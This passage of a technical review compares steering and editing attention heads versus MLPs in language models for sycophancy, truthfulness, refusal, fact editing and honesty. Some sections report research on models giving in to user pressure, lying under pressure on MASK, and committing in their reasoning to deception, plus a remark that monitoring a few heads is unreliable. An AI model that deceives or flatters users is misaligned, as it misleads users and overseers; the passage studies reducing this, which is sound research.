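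As in ITI, they steered the model by adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the activation, scaled by the activation's standard deviation in that direction. A negative multiple should make the model less sycophantic. They also tried random vectors with the same mean and variance as the probe's weights, and a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful. The table gives accuracy after the user's challenge (higher is better) and the sycophancy rate (lower is better), both in percent.

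| Edit | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: sycophancy | Llama: accuracy | Llama: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 40.7 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| System prompt | 48.1 | 40.7 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| Heads, probe direction | 53.6 | 34.4 | 49.3 | 25.0 |
| Heads, random direction | 42.7 | 45.1 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| MLP, probe direction | 39.6 | 43.9 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
| MLP, random direction | 45.1 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 44.7 |
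| Residual stream, probe direction | 46.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 44.2 |

Editing attention heads gave the highest accuracy and the lowest sycophancy rate in both models. Editing the MLP along its probe direction gave lower accuracy than editing it along a random direction in both models, even though the probe itself was highly accurate. The probe direction also gave a slightly higher sycophancy rate than a random direction in Gemma, and about the same rate in Llama. Every edit to Llama, including the random ones, lowered the sycophancy rate by at least seven points, so much of the MLP edit's apparent benefit there may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

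The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. Converted to counts, they show that the head edits helped the two models in different ways. In Llama, the number of correct answers abandoned after the challenge fell from 44 to 21, while the number of wrong answers corrected hardly changed, from 20 to 18. In Gemma, abandoned answers fell only from 35 to 31, which could easily be chance, while corrections rose from 19 to 29. The edit therefore helped Gemma mostly by improving its second answers, rather than by making it keep its first ones.

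The advantage of heads was also less consistent in a second experiment, which used a different split of the questions, a different judge and the same head settings. Accuracy after the challenge rose from 36.0% to 45.7% in Gemma, but only from 36.0% to 39.6% in Llama.

Editing heads also gave steadier control. With heads, the sycophancy rate mostly moved in the expected direction as the strength changed between −10 and 10, while with MLPs and the residual stream it moved erratically. Editing more MLPs gave worse results. At a strength of −10, editing one MLP in Llama raised accuracy after the challenge to 41.5%, but editing four lowered it to 36.0% and lowered the accuracy of first answers from 51.8% to 41.5%. Some of the text also became incoherent.

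Genadi and colleagues tuned the head edits more thoroughly. They searched a grid of strengths and numbers of heads, whereas for MLPs they varied the strength in individual layers and chose a setting based on the results. On Llama, that setting scored 39.8%, lower than the 41.5% for the single-MLP edit just described. Both scores are far below the 49.3% for heads, so better tuning of this kind would probably not have closed the gap.

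The choice of direction is a more serious problem. ITI's tests showed that probe weights steer less well than the difference between means, even on heads. An MLP output has many more coordinates than a head, so a probe has more chances to find a signal that can be read but doesn't affect the model's behavior. The residual-stream results also suggest that the direction matters. Adding a vector to the stream after a layer is the same operation as adding it to that layer's MLP output, yet the stream's probe direction scored seven points higher than the MLP's in Gemma. The experiment therefore shows that the probe directions of MLP outputs are poor steering vectors for sycophancy, but a better vector at the same place might work.

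Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering heads works because attention carries the user's doubt to the position where the model writes its reply. In Gemma, the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue, including the user's objection, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly. They also say that steering these heads makes the model attend less to the objection. Adding an offset to a head's output could change attention only in later layers. A simpler possibility is that the offset cancels part of what the head has copied from the objection.

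Even on attention heads, a truthfulness edit doesn't replace a sycophancy edit. When Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma along ITI's truthful direction, its first and second answers both became more accurate, but its sycophancy rate stayed about the same. The two properties shared about a third of their top 32 heads. Their directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22, so steering a head away from sycophancy also moves it slightly towards truth.

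### From steering vectors to weight edits

*Steer2Edit* uses steering vectors to find which heads and MLP units ("neurons" in the paper) already push the model towards or away from a behaviour, and then changes their weights. A single scoring rule sets how strongly to edit each component.

For each layer, the method computes one steering vector from the attention outputs and another from the MLP outputs. Each vector is the difference between the average activations on responses with and without the desired behaviour. For truthfulness, the responses are the model's own answers to TruthfulQA questions, which a separate language model labels as truthful or hallucinated.

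The method treats each head's slice of W_O as one component and each column of the MLP's final matrix, which belongs to a single hidden unit, as another. If W is the component's matrix, h its input and v̂ the steering vector scaled to length one, the edit is

$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat v\,\hat k^\top, \qquad \hat k = \frac{W^\top v}{\lVert W^\top v\rVert}$$

This is a rank-one edit, like ROME's, but it does something simpler. Multiplying the edited matrix by h and taking the part of the result along v̂ gives

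$$\hat v\cdot(W+\Delta W)\,h = \left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\lVert W^\top \hat v\rVert}\right)\hat v\cdot W h$$

The edit therefore multiplies the component's contribution along v̂ by a constant and leaves the rest of its output unchanged. If the norm in the denominator is 2, λ = 0.5 increases the contribution by 25% and λ = −1 halves it.

The sign and size of λ depend on how well the component's output for its average input μ lines up with the steering vector:

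$$g = \cos(v, W\mu), \qquad \lambda = \operatorname{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g|-\rho\alpha,\;0)}{\rho\,(1-\alpha)}$$

Here ρ and α are settings. The edit strengthens components that promote the behaviour on average, weakens those that counteract it, and leaves those with |g| below ρα unchanged. For example, with ρ = 0.12 and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.06. A head with g = 0.10 gets λ = 0.67, and a head with g = 0.05 gets no edit.

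Tuning was similar for heads and MLPs. Each had its own ρ, and the search began with the same five values for both. It then narrowed to the most promising range for each model and behaviour, and dropped a component if editing it had little effect.

*Steer2Edit* tests each behaviour on two models. The search dropped the MLP edits for truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B-IT and the head edits for shorter reasoning in Qwen3-4B-Thinking. In the best settings, the edits for truthfulness and for refusing harmful requests were mainly to a few heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over many MLP units across many layers. In a further test that edited only heads or only MLPs, head edits gave larger gains in truthfulness and safety for a similar loss of other abilities, and MLP edits shortened the reasoning more.

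The numbers of edited heads and edited MLP units are hard to compare directly. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 heads per layer but more than ten thousand MLP units, so a typical head accounts for a far larger share of its block's output than a typical unit does. A head's output is therefore more likely to line up with the block's steering vector and pass the threshold. Editing a few heads and editing many units could be changes of similar overall size. The test that edits one kind of component at a time is better evidence because it compares the effects of the edits.

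The truthfulness score is also doubtful. It compares one true answer with one false one, so guessing would score 50%. The edit raised LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct from 40.3% to 53.1%, while its average on mathematics, coding and common-sense tests fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. But a variant that edited components without any threshold scored 58.0% for truthfulness and 0% on all three other tests. A Gemma variant that averaged 2.0% on the other tests scored 58.7% for truthfulness. A model that can no longer answer simple questions can therefore beat the full method, so the score must partly reflect something other than truth, such as answer length.

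Two checks make the gain more credible. The edited LLaMA model also improved on a second hallucination test, Expert-FACTOR, from 41.5% to 54.2%. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the original judge in labelling the example answers, the truthfulness score still rose to 50.6%, and the average on the other tests stayed about the same. Neither check compares editing heads with editing MLPs.

The edit had a larger effect on safety. It raised LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate on harmful requests disguised by two jailbreak methods from 49.9% to 88.2%, but lowered its average on the three other tests from 35.5% to 28.0%. For reasoning, the edit shortened Qwen3-4B-Thinking's answers to a set of mathematics problems from 6,675 to 4,045 tokens.

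The reasoning direction may partly represent question difficulty, because it comes from the shortest and longest 5% of a model's answers to school mathematics questions, and the longer answers mostly belong to harder questions. The result is still the clearest sign that the better component to edit depends on the behaviour, since the same scoring rule favoured heads for truthfulness and MLPs for reasoning.

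### Rewriting facts by steering

After measuring which components support a new fact once an editing method has inserted it, Cao and colleagues tried to insert facts by steering alone. Their method, MEGA, collects activations at the last token of two sets of prompts, one with the behaviour they want to change and one with the behaviour they want. It compresses the activations to 512 dimensions and fits a linear map,

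$$m(h) = A h + b$$

that turns the first set's distribution of activations into the second's. During generation, MEGA applies the map in a range of layers, but only if a separate detector judges that the prompt is about the edited fact.

They applied this procedure to the whole attention output, the MLP output, the residual stream just after attention, and the residual stream after the layer. They tested it on 120 false facts from CounterFact. Accuracy is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the original prompt, and generalisation is the same share for rephrased prompts. Specificity is the share of unrelated prompts on which the model behaves as before. The table shows results in percent for GPT-2 XL with edits in layers 15 to 40 and for LLaMA-2-7B with edits in layers 13 to 31, and includes ROME for comparison.

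| Model | Edit | Accuracy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Attention output | 98.3 | 79.2 | 87.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | MLP output | 3.3 | 2.5 | 99.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Stream after attention | 99.2 | 92.5 | 87.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Stream after layer | 98.3 | 89.2 | 87.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100 | 80 | 86 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Attention output | 94.2 | 82.5 | 88.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | MLP output | 0.0 | 0.8 | 88.8 |
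| LLaMA-2-7B | Stream after attention | 99.2 | 91.3 | 88.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Stream after layer | 90.8 | 77.9 | 88.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | ROME | 100 | 81 | 91 |

Steering MLP outputs almost never inserted the new fact. Its high specificity in GPT-2 XL is no advantage, because an edit that does nothing scores 100% on that measure. In LLaMA-2-7B, specificity was the same for all four steering edits, probably because the detector wrongly flagged the same unrelated prompts as relevant each time and all four edits then changed the model's behaviour. If so, the MLP edits in LLaMA-2-7B did affect the model, but not in the intended way.

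Averages over several measures can hide this failure. On Popular, a second dataset that also tests whether related facts change accordingly, one MLP edit to GPT-2 XL and one attention edit in the same layers had nearly equal averages, 42.4% and 42.8%. However, the MLP edit inserted only 5.0% of the facts, while the attention edit inserted 39.2%.

Cao and colleagues chose these layers because attention there had contributed most to new answers, which could favour attention edits. But MLP edits also failed everywhere else the researchers tried them on CounterFact, with an accuracy of at most 4.2%. The success of attention edits depended on location. They inserted 22.5% of the facts when made in GPT-2 XL's last 17 layers, but 0.8% when made in its first 17 layers or in any of the seven single layers tested.

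Making the MLP's output resemble its output on the target prompts fails, but the MLP's location can't be the reason. Edits to the residual stream after a layer inserted more than 90% of the facts in both models, and any such edit could equally be added to that layer's MLP output. The failure suggests that MLP outputs at the last token contain little of the new answer. This fits the three-step account of recall, in which attention brings the answer to the end of the prompt.

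ROME's near-perfect accuracy supports the same explanation. It also edits an MLP, but computes the change from activations at the subject's last token. Whether attention or an MLP is the better place to edit a fact therefore depends on the token position. MEGA's results favour attention at the end of the prompt and have little bearing on MLP edits at the subject. They also concern whole attention outputs, so they don't show whether editing a few heads would be enough.

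### Steering single activations

All the experiments so far compare whole heads or attention outputs with MLPs. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that these units are too large, because one activation vector mixes entries that help with a task and entries that harm it.

One demonstration uses LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The model answered 70.5% correctly without an edit, 71.6% with ITI and 73.7% when SADI, a method that scales activations, steered one head in layer 27. Steering only entry 84 of that head's 128 entries gave 74.5%. Steering other entries lowered accuracy or made no difference, and results varied in the same way across the entries of an MLP output in layer 20.

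Picking the best of many entries by its result makes it look better than it is. Feng and colleagues also show that, on one question, strengthening entry 84 makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. An entry that only favours "yes" would raise accuracy in a model that outputs "no" too often, without improving its understanding of the questions.

Their method, AUSteer, avoids picking entries by their effect on accuracy. It takes pairs of good and bad responses and measures, for each entry, how often the activation is higher for the good response (r⁺) and how often it is higher for the bad one (r⁻). The larger of the two is the entry's score. The method selects the highest-scoring entries in the whole model and scales each one:

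$$\hat x = (1+\gamma)\,x, \qquad \gamma = \begin{cases}\alpha\, r^+ & \text{if } r^+ > r^-\\ -\alpha\, r^- & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If an entry is higher for the good response in 90 of 100 pairs, its score is 0.9, and setting α = 2 multiplies the entry by 2.8. The score only counts how often the good response has the higher activation, so entries from layers with large activations have no advantage.

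Feng and colleagues ran AUSteer once on head outputs and once on MLPs. Both versions use the same rule to choose entries, edit at most 100 of them in the same way, and have the same two settings to tune. In LLaMA-2-7B, they also choose from the same number of entries, since a layer's head outputs and its MLP output both have 4,096. These similarities make this the fairest of the four comparisons. The table shows average accuracy on three common-sense and two mathematics tests, followed by the gain in win rate, which is how much more often GPT-5 mini preferred the steered model's responses to open-ended requests.

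| Model | Accuracy: no edit | Accuracy: heads | Accuracy: MLPs | Win-rate gain: heads | Win-rate gain: MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.01 | 59.64 | 61.34 | 16.0 | 22.0 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 78.21 | 82.83 | 83.96 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.64 | 83.21 | 81.50 | 26.0 | 34.0 |

MLP edits gave higher accuracy than attention-head edits in two of the three models and a larger gain in win rate in all three. On a test of how well steering reduces toxic text, the two kinds of edit scored within a point of each other.

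The lead of MLP edits in accuracy depends on a single test, COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. MLP edits scored 7.4 points higher on it in LLaMA and 6.6 points higher in Gemma. Without COPA, they led by 0.3 points in LLaMA and trailed by 0.2 in Gemma. There was no clear winner in three other models either. Averaged over BoolQ, COPA and a third common-sense test, MLPs were 0.6 points ahead in LLaMA3.1-8B, and heads were 0.2 points ahead in LLaMA2-13B and 0.3 in Gemma2-27B. The MLP advantage in win rate is more consistent, but it comes from one dataset and an AI judge.

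*Steer2Edit* independently tests AUSteer on the safety task with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Scaling 2,000 attention entries raised the refusal rate to 87.5%, but more than halved the average on the three other tests, from 35.5% to 16.0%. Scaling 100 MLP entries raised the refusal rate to 77.2% and lowered the average only to 30.2%. ITI on 96 heads did worse than the MLP edit on both measures, at 70.5% and 27.2%. So a small MLP edit can make a model considerably safer, even though the weight edits suggested that safety depends mostly on heads. The search covered 32 settings, but the paper reports only these two, so it's unclear how well scaling 100 attention entries would have worked.

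AUSteer's success doesn't prove that single entries are the natural unit. On heads, it beat SADI's average accuracy by 0.2 points in LLaMA, 0.8 in Gemma and 2.4 in Qwen, but it also differs from SADI in how it scores and scales activations. There is also a theoretical objection. For any invertible matrix R, replacing a head's value matrix W_V with RW_V and its output matrix W_O with W_O R⁻¹ leaves the model's behaviour unchanged:

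$$W_O R^{-1}\,(R\,z) = W_O\, z$$

However, the individual entries of the head's output can change completely, so nothing in the architecture makes entry 84 more meaningful than a mixture of all 128 entries. Training may still produce useful single entries, and the results suggest that it does. But a direction within a head could be as selective as a single entry while using information from all 128.

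These experiments with AUSteer show that steering MLP outputs can work well when a method scales a few well-chosen entries. None of them used TruthfulQA, so they don't show that this would make a model more truthful.

### Methods that choose the site during training

JoLA learns where to edit, using gates that training can open or close. Adila and Cooper describe it as learning the steering vectors and their locations together. TruthX edits both attention and MLP outputs to make a model more truthful.

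Methods that edit both components don't automatically show which is the better site. Whether a gate stays open depends on which others are open, so the gate at a site that works well alone may close because another site already has the same effect. To compare the components, one would have to remove the edits to one and retune the edits to the other. Switching off half of a jointly tuned edit without retuning could make either half look weaker than it is, as happened when Qiu and colleagues applied only one of SEA's two projections.

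The table lists the results by behaviour.

| Study | Behaviour | Better site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genadi and colleagues | Giving in to a user's doubt | Heads | Probe weights as directions, and more tuning for heads |
| *Steer2Edit* | Truthfulness | Heads | Broken models score higher on the truthfulness test |
| *Steer2Edit* | Refusing harmful requests | Heads | Heads and MLP units differ greatly in size |
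| *Steer2Edit* | Shorter reasoning | MLPs | Direction may partly represent how hard a question is |
| Cao and colleagues | Giving a new answer to a factual question | Whole attention output | Uses activations from the last token, where MLPs may contain little of the answer |
| Feng and colleagues | Common sense and mathematics | MLPs in two of three main models, heads in the third | MLPs' lead depends on one test |
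| Feng and colleagues | Responses that people prefer | MLPs | One dataset and an AI judge |

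## What probes and successful edits show about where truthfulness lives

When editing a few heads makes a model more truthful, the claim that truthfulness is located in those heads can mean three things. The heads may carry information about truth, so that a probe can distinguish true answers from false ones. The model may use that information, so that removing it changes the answers. Or the heads may be the best place to edit. A component can carry information that the model doesn't use, and even a component it does use may be a poor place to edit.

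### A model with three heads

Suppose a model gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. Heads A and B both output 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. Head C outputs 1 for a popular answer and 0 for any other. Later layers ignore A, limit B's output to the range from −1 to 1, and multiply C's output by 3:

$$\text{score} = \operatorname{clip}(B) + 3C$$

For the question about cracking your knuckles, this gives:

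| Answer | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular happens | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| You may develop arthritis | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Your fingers fall off | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The model picks arthritis. A probe on A would be perfectly accurate, but switching A off changes nothing. Switching B off would leave the model unable to tell true answers from false ones when neither is popular. But no edit to B can correct the arthritis answer, because the true answer can score at most 1 and the myth scores at least 2.

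Switching off head C makes the model choose the true answer. But a probe on C would do no better than guessing if true and false answers were equally popular in the probe's training examples. A search with probes could therefore rank the best head to edit last.

In real models too, accurate probes can give poor steering directions. Genadi and colleagues trained MLP probes that detected sycophancy with high accuracy, but steering with the probes' directions worked poorly.

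### Removing information from a model

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses some information by removing it from an activation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. The simplest version removes one direction by multiplying the activation by I − vvᵀ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that removal can be incomplete or can affect other concepts. A model may then fail because the edit damaged something else.

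If removing information from a model harms its performance, removing random directions as a control helps test whether the model used that information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares three removal methods. INLP trains a series of probes and removes the direction each one finds. In two of three cases, removing random directions harmed the model's performance on its main task more than INLP did, so the harm from INLP was no evidence that the model used the information. The other two methods, mean projection and LEACE, are more precise and passed this test. Mean projection removes only the direction between the averages of the two groups, and LEACE makes the smallest change that stops linear probes from working.

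ITI's probe ranking shows only that some heads carry information about truth. To test whether the model uses that information, one could remove the truth direction from the top 48 heads, remove random directions from the same heads in separate runs, and compare the answers.

### Truth signals by depth

The spectral editing paper also measures how strongly each layer's activations differ between factual and hallucinated answers. Qiu and colleagues call this measure the layer's signature. They put n activations from factual answers and n from hallucinated ones side by side in a matrix X, which has d rows and 2n columns. A second matrix, Y, has two rows and labels each column as factual (1, 0) or hallucinated (0, 1). The signature is the sum of the singular values of their cross-covariance:

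$$\Omega = \frac{1}{2n}\,X\,Y^\top, \qquad \text{signature} = \sum_j \sigma_j(\Omega)$$

This formula simplifies, because the two columns of Ω are half the average factual activation, μ⁺/2, and half the average hallucinated one, μ⁻/2. The method assumes that activations average zero overall, so μ⁻ = −μ⁺. Ω then has only one singular value above zero, and

$$\text{signature} = \frac{\lVert \mu^+ - \mu^- \rVert}{2\sqrt{2}}$$

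Apart from a constant, the signature is therefore the length of the difference between means. ITI uses the same kind of difference vector as an offset.

Qiu and colleagues calculated signatures for six models using HaluEval. In most of them, the signature was highest in the top layers, nearest the output. In Gemma, it was high in both the bottom and top layers. The researchers suggest that differences in training data may lead models to distribute information about truth differently.

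The signature depends on the size of the activations and on how well they separate the two kinds of answers. Doubling every activation in a layer doubles its signature but leaves a probe's accuracy unchanged. MLP outputs often grow towards the end of a network, which could produce a peak there even if earlier layers separated the answers equally well. Qiu and colleagues normalise the values before plotting them, but this doesn't solve the problem if it only rescales each model's curve. The signature's dependence on size may also help explain why ITI's best probes were in earlier layers, although those probes used attention heads rather than MLP outputs.

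Editing LLaMA's last three layers worked better than editing its first three, which fits LLaMA's signature. Qiu and colleagues ran this ablation only on LLaMA-2-Chat-7B. Gemma would provide a stronger test, since its signature suggests that editing the bottom layers should work there too.

### Spreading an honesty edit over many layers

Because a truth signal appears in many layers, an edit could target one layer or several. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) tested this question for honesty in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, using the MASK benchmark. MASK uses a neutral prompt to find out what a model believes about a fact, then a second prompt that pressures it to say something false. The model counts as honest if its statement under pressure matches its stated belief.

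For each layer ℓ, they record how the residual stream differs between honest and dishonest examples, and take the main direction of these differences, d_ℓ. They then add α_ℓ d_ℓ to the stream after each layer, with strengths that follow a bell curve:

$$\alpha_\ell = \exp\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In a model with 32 layers, μ = 16 and σ = 4 would give layer 16 a strength of 1, layers 12 and 20 a strength of 0.61, and layers 8 and 24 a strength of 0.14. Steering with these strengths is equivalent to adding offsets to many MLP outputs at once.

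Bell-curve steering beat both no steering and single-layer steering in six of seven models according to the paper's abstract and results section, but in five according to its conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's honesty score rose from 20.8 to 38.0. The table also covers three other models, including the one where single-layer steering worked better.

| Model | No steering | Single layer | Bell curve |
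|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

Góral and colleagues chose the steering layer and strength on a quarter of MASK, then reported scores on the whole benchmark. Both Qwen models still scored lower with single-layer steering than with no steering, which suggests that the settings chosen on that quarter didn't generalize well to the rest.

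In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, distributing the edit's strength across layers in a bell curve worked better than three alternatives with the same total strength: equal strength in every layer, random strengths, and equal strength in a block of layers around the best single one. The distribution therefore matters, but a wide range of layers can contribute to the edit.

The best single layer for honesty in Llama-3.1-8B was layer 10 of 32, well before the top layers where most models' signatures peak. The two papers study different models, activations and properties (honesty in one, truthfulness in the other), so they don't contradict each other. Still, someone who picked a layer by its signature might have missed the best one for honesty.

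### The best possible edit on random heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether ITI's success with a few heads is evidence that truthfulness is located in them. They edited the 16 heads in Alpaca-7B with the most accurate probes and compared the results with edits to 16 random sets of 16 heads.

With ITI's own offsets, editing the probe-selected heads gave a much higher combined score for truthful and informative answers than editing random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect. But the random heads might have failed because their offsets were poor. ITI calculates its offsets from the same activations as its probes, so if a head's activations barely differ between true and false answers, its offset will be mostly noise.

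Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. For each question x, with a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻, training minimises

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

where π is the probability under the edited model and π₀ under the original. This loss, from a method called IPO, is zero when the edit has raised the log-probability of the true answer, relative to the false one, by exactly 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, the target is 5, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 150. Having a target discourages the edit from changing the model more than necessary.

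The edit changes a layer's attention output, a_i, to

$$a_i + (c\cdot z_i)\sum_{h\in S} W_O^h\, b^h$$

Here S is the set of selected heads in that layer, and z_i is the concatenated outputs of all the layer's heads. The vector b^h works like ITI's offset for head h, and c · z_i sets the strength separately for each token. Training finds both b and c.

Wang and Veitch trained this edit with all heads available and got nearly perfect scores for both truthfulness and informativeness. Training it on only the 16 heads selected by probes gave about as good results, but training it on 16 random heads often worked just as well. The success of the edit on the probe-selected heads is therefore not strong evidence that truthfulness is located in them.

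Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five did as well as all heads edited together, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If these 24 are typical, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would each be enough on its own.

A successful edit at one location is evidence that the behaviour is located there only if the same edit works less well elsewhere. Editing ITI's selected heads worked better than editing other heads when using ITI's offsets, but not when using trained ones. Wang and Veitch add that monitoring a small set of heads is not a reliable way to tell whether a model is truthful, because changes to unrelated heads can alter its answers.

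The single-head result is less striking than it seems, because only b is restricted to the selected head. The vector c can read from all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit to a random head might rely on information from other heads. Repeating the test with a constant strength would rule this out. *LoFiT* trained constant offsets, and its random heads scored about 11 points lower on MC1 than its selected ones.

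Differences between the tests may also explain part of this gap. Wang and Veitch mainly judged written answers. On multiple choice, they too found a small advantage for probe-selected heads. They also trained and tested on TruthfulQA, whose typical style of true answers might be easy to produce from many heads.

### Causal tracing and the best layer for changing a fact

Causal tracing, which restores activations to find where a model recalls a fact, should be a better guide than probes because it measures effects on the answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* examines whether it predicts where an edit will work. Its authors traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to replace each fact by editing the MLP in one of nine layers. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the success of the edit:

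$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

A score of 1 means that the edited model gives the new answer a probability of 1. In layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13). Across all layers, the choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the score. Adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

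These figures are partly due to ROME's average score, which was above 96% in every tested layer except the last and left little variation for tracing to explain. But the paper also describes versions of the task that are closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or making it more likely. In these versions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the correct answer after noise had hidden the subject, which is almost the same task as tracing.

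One proposed explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. For example, an edit in layer 6 could change the answer even if the fact normally depends on layers 16 to 20.

Tracing has some use for editing, because it correctly identified the subject's last token as the best position for ROME. The experiments compared only MLP layers with each other, on simple facts and models with at most six billion parameters, so they give no direct evidence on whether heads or MLPs are better to edit for truthfulness.

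### Choosing heads by their effect on long answers

One could object that these studies used the wrong method to find heads or layers. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (GCM), Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) select heads by each head's effect on whole answers.

1. Write 50 pairs of prompts that differ in one small detail, such as whether they ask for prose or verse. Record the model's answer to each.
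2. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace one head's output with its output on the contrasting prompt.
3. Compare how likely the model now is to produce each of the two recorded answers, r_c from the contrasting prompt and r_o from the original:

$$\text{IE}_h = \log \pi_h(r_c) - \log \pi_h(r_o)$$

4. Repeat this for every head, average over the pairs, and steer the heads with the highest scores.

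Here π_h is the probability when the prompt is the original one but the output of head h is replaced. A faster version estimates the scores of all heads from two forward runs and one backward run for each pair. Another version switches each head off instead of replacing its output.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared heads chosen by GCM, by ITI's probe ranking and at random, and steered each set in three ways. They tested three behaviours (refusing requests, giving more critical feedback and writing in verse) on three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency. The table gives the average success rate.

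| How heads were selected | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GCM, replacing outputs | 40% |
| GCM, fast estimate | 40% |
| Probes | 34% |
| Random | 27% |
| GCM, switching heads off | 26% |

These averages cover 120 combinations of strength and number of heads, many of which nobody would choose in practice. They measure how well a selection of heads works when poorly tuned more than how well it works at its best. One in twelve combinations edits every head, so the selection makes no difference in those cases.

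Causal selection helped most with simple edits. At least one version of GCM was significantly better in 17 of 18 comparisons with probes or random heads when the edit added the difference between means. That fell to 14 of 18 when the edit replaced each head's output with a scaled average, and to eight of 18 with ReFT, which trains the edit. This agrees with Wang and Veitch's finding that training can make up for a poor choice of heads.

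GCM shows that localisation can help with steering. It also gives better evidence than a probe that the model uses a head, because replacing the head's output makes a different answer more likely. But the selected heads aren't necessarily the best place to edit. On some models and tasks, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues got similar results by steering every head at once, although this sometimes made answers less fluent or relevant. When the goal was more critical feedback, steering a random 3% of heads in Qwen could succeed every time on the original prompts.

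Steering only a few heads didn't consistently protect other abilities either. Steering the smallest sets of relevant heads tended to lower MMLU scores the most, while weakly steering all heads did little harm. This weakens ITI's argument for leaving most heads alone, at least for these behaviours.

Truthfulness wasn't among the tasks, and it would be harder to test this way because GCM needs two similar prompts that lead to different answers, while each TruthfulQA item is a single question with true and false answers. Researchers could create a second prompt by asking the model to answer as someone who believes popular myths, but the method might then find heads involved in role-playing rather than truthfulness.

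### Selected heads in other tasks

The choice of heads matters a great deal for deception, which is closer to truthfulness. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes an experiment on models that commit, in their written reasoning, to deceiving someone. Replacing the outputs of selected heads with outputs from honest examples reduced this behavior by 57.6% in a 7B version of Qwen. The same replacement reduced it by 10.4% in random heads and by 12.4% in random heads from the same layers as the selected ones. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed a similar gap. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter for deception, but it doesn't establish how well a trained edit would work on other heads.

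*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) reports the opposite result in models that process images. It reports that switching off heads can reveal which ones a model needs, but that steering the selected heads worked no better than steering random heads from the same layers. Results also varied widely between random sets, so earlier studies, which compared their selected heads with just one random set, could have found an advantage by luck. GCM's random heads came from any layer, so part of its advantage may come from choosing better layers rather than better heads.

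Causal tests can also show that MLPs matter more than attention heads. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied models that get the sign of a mathematical answer wrong and found that the best single head had less than 7% of the combined effect of the MLPs. Switching off all the attention in one important layer of a Qwen model corrected none of its 191 errors. Some late heads in Gemma had no direct effect on the answer but still influenced it through later MLPs. GCM's tests ranked only attention heads, so they couldn't have shown that a behaviour depends mainly on MLPs.
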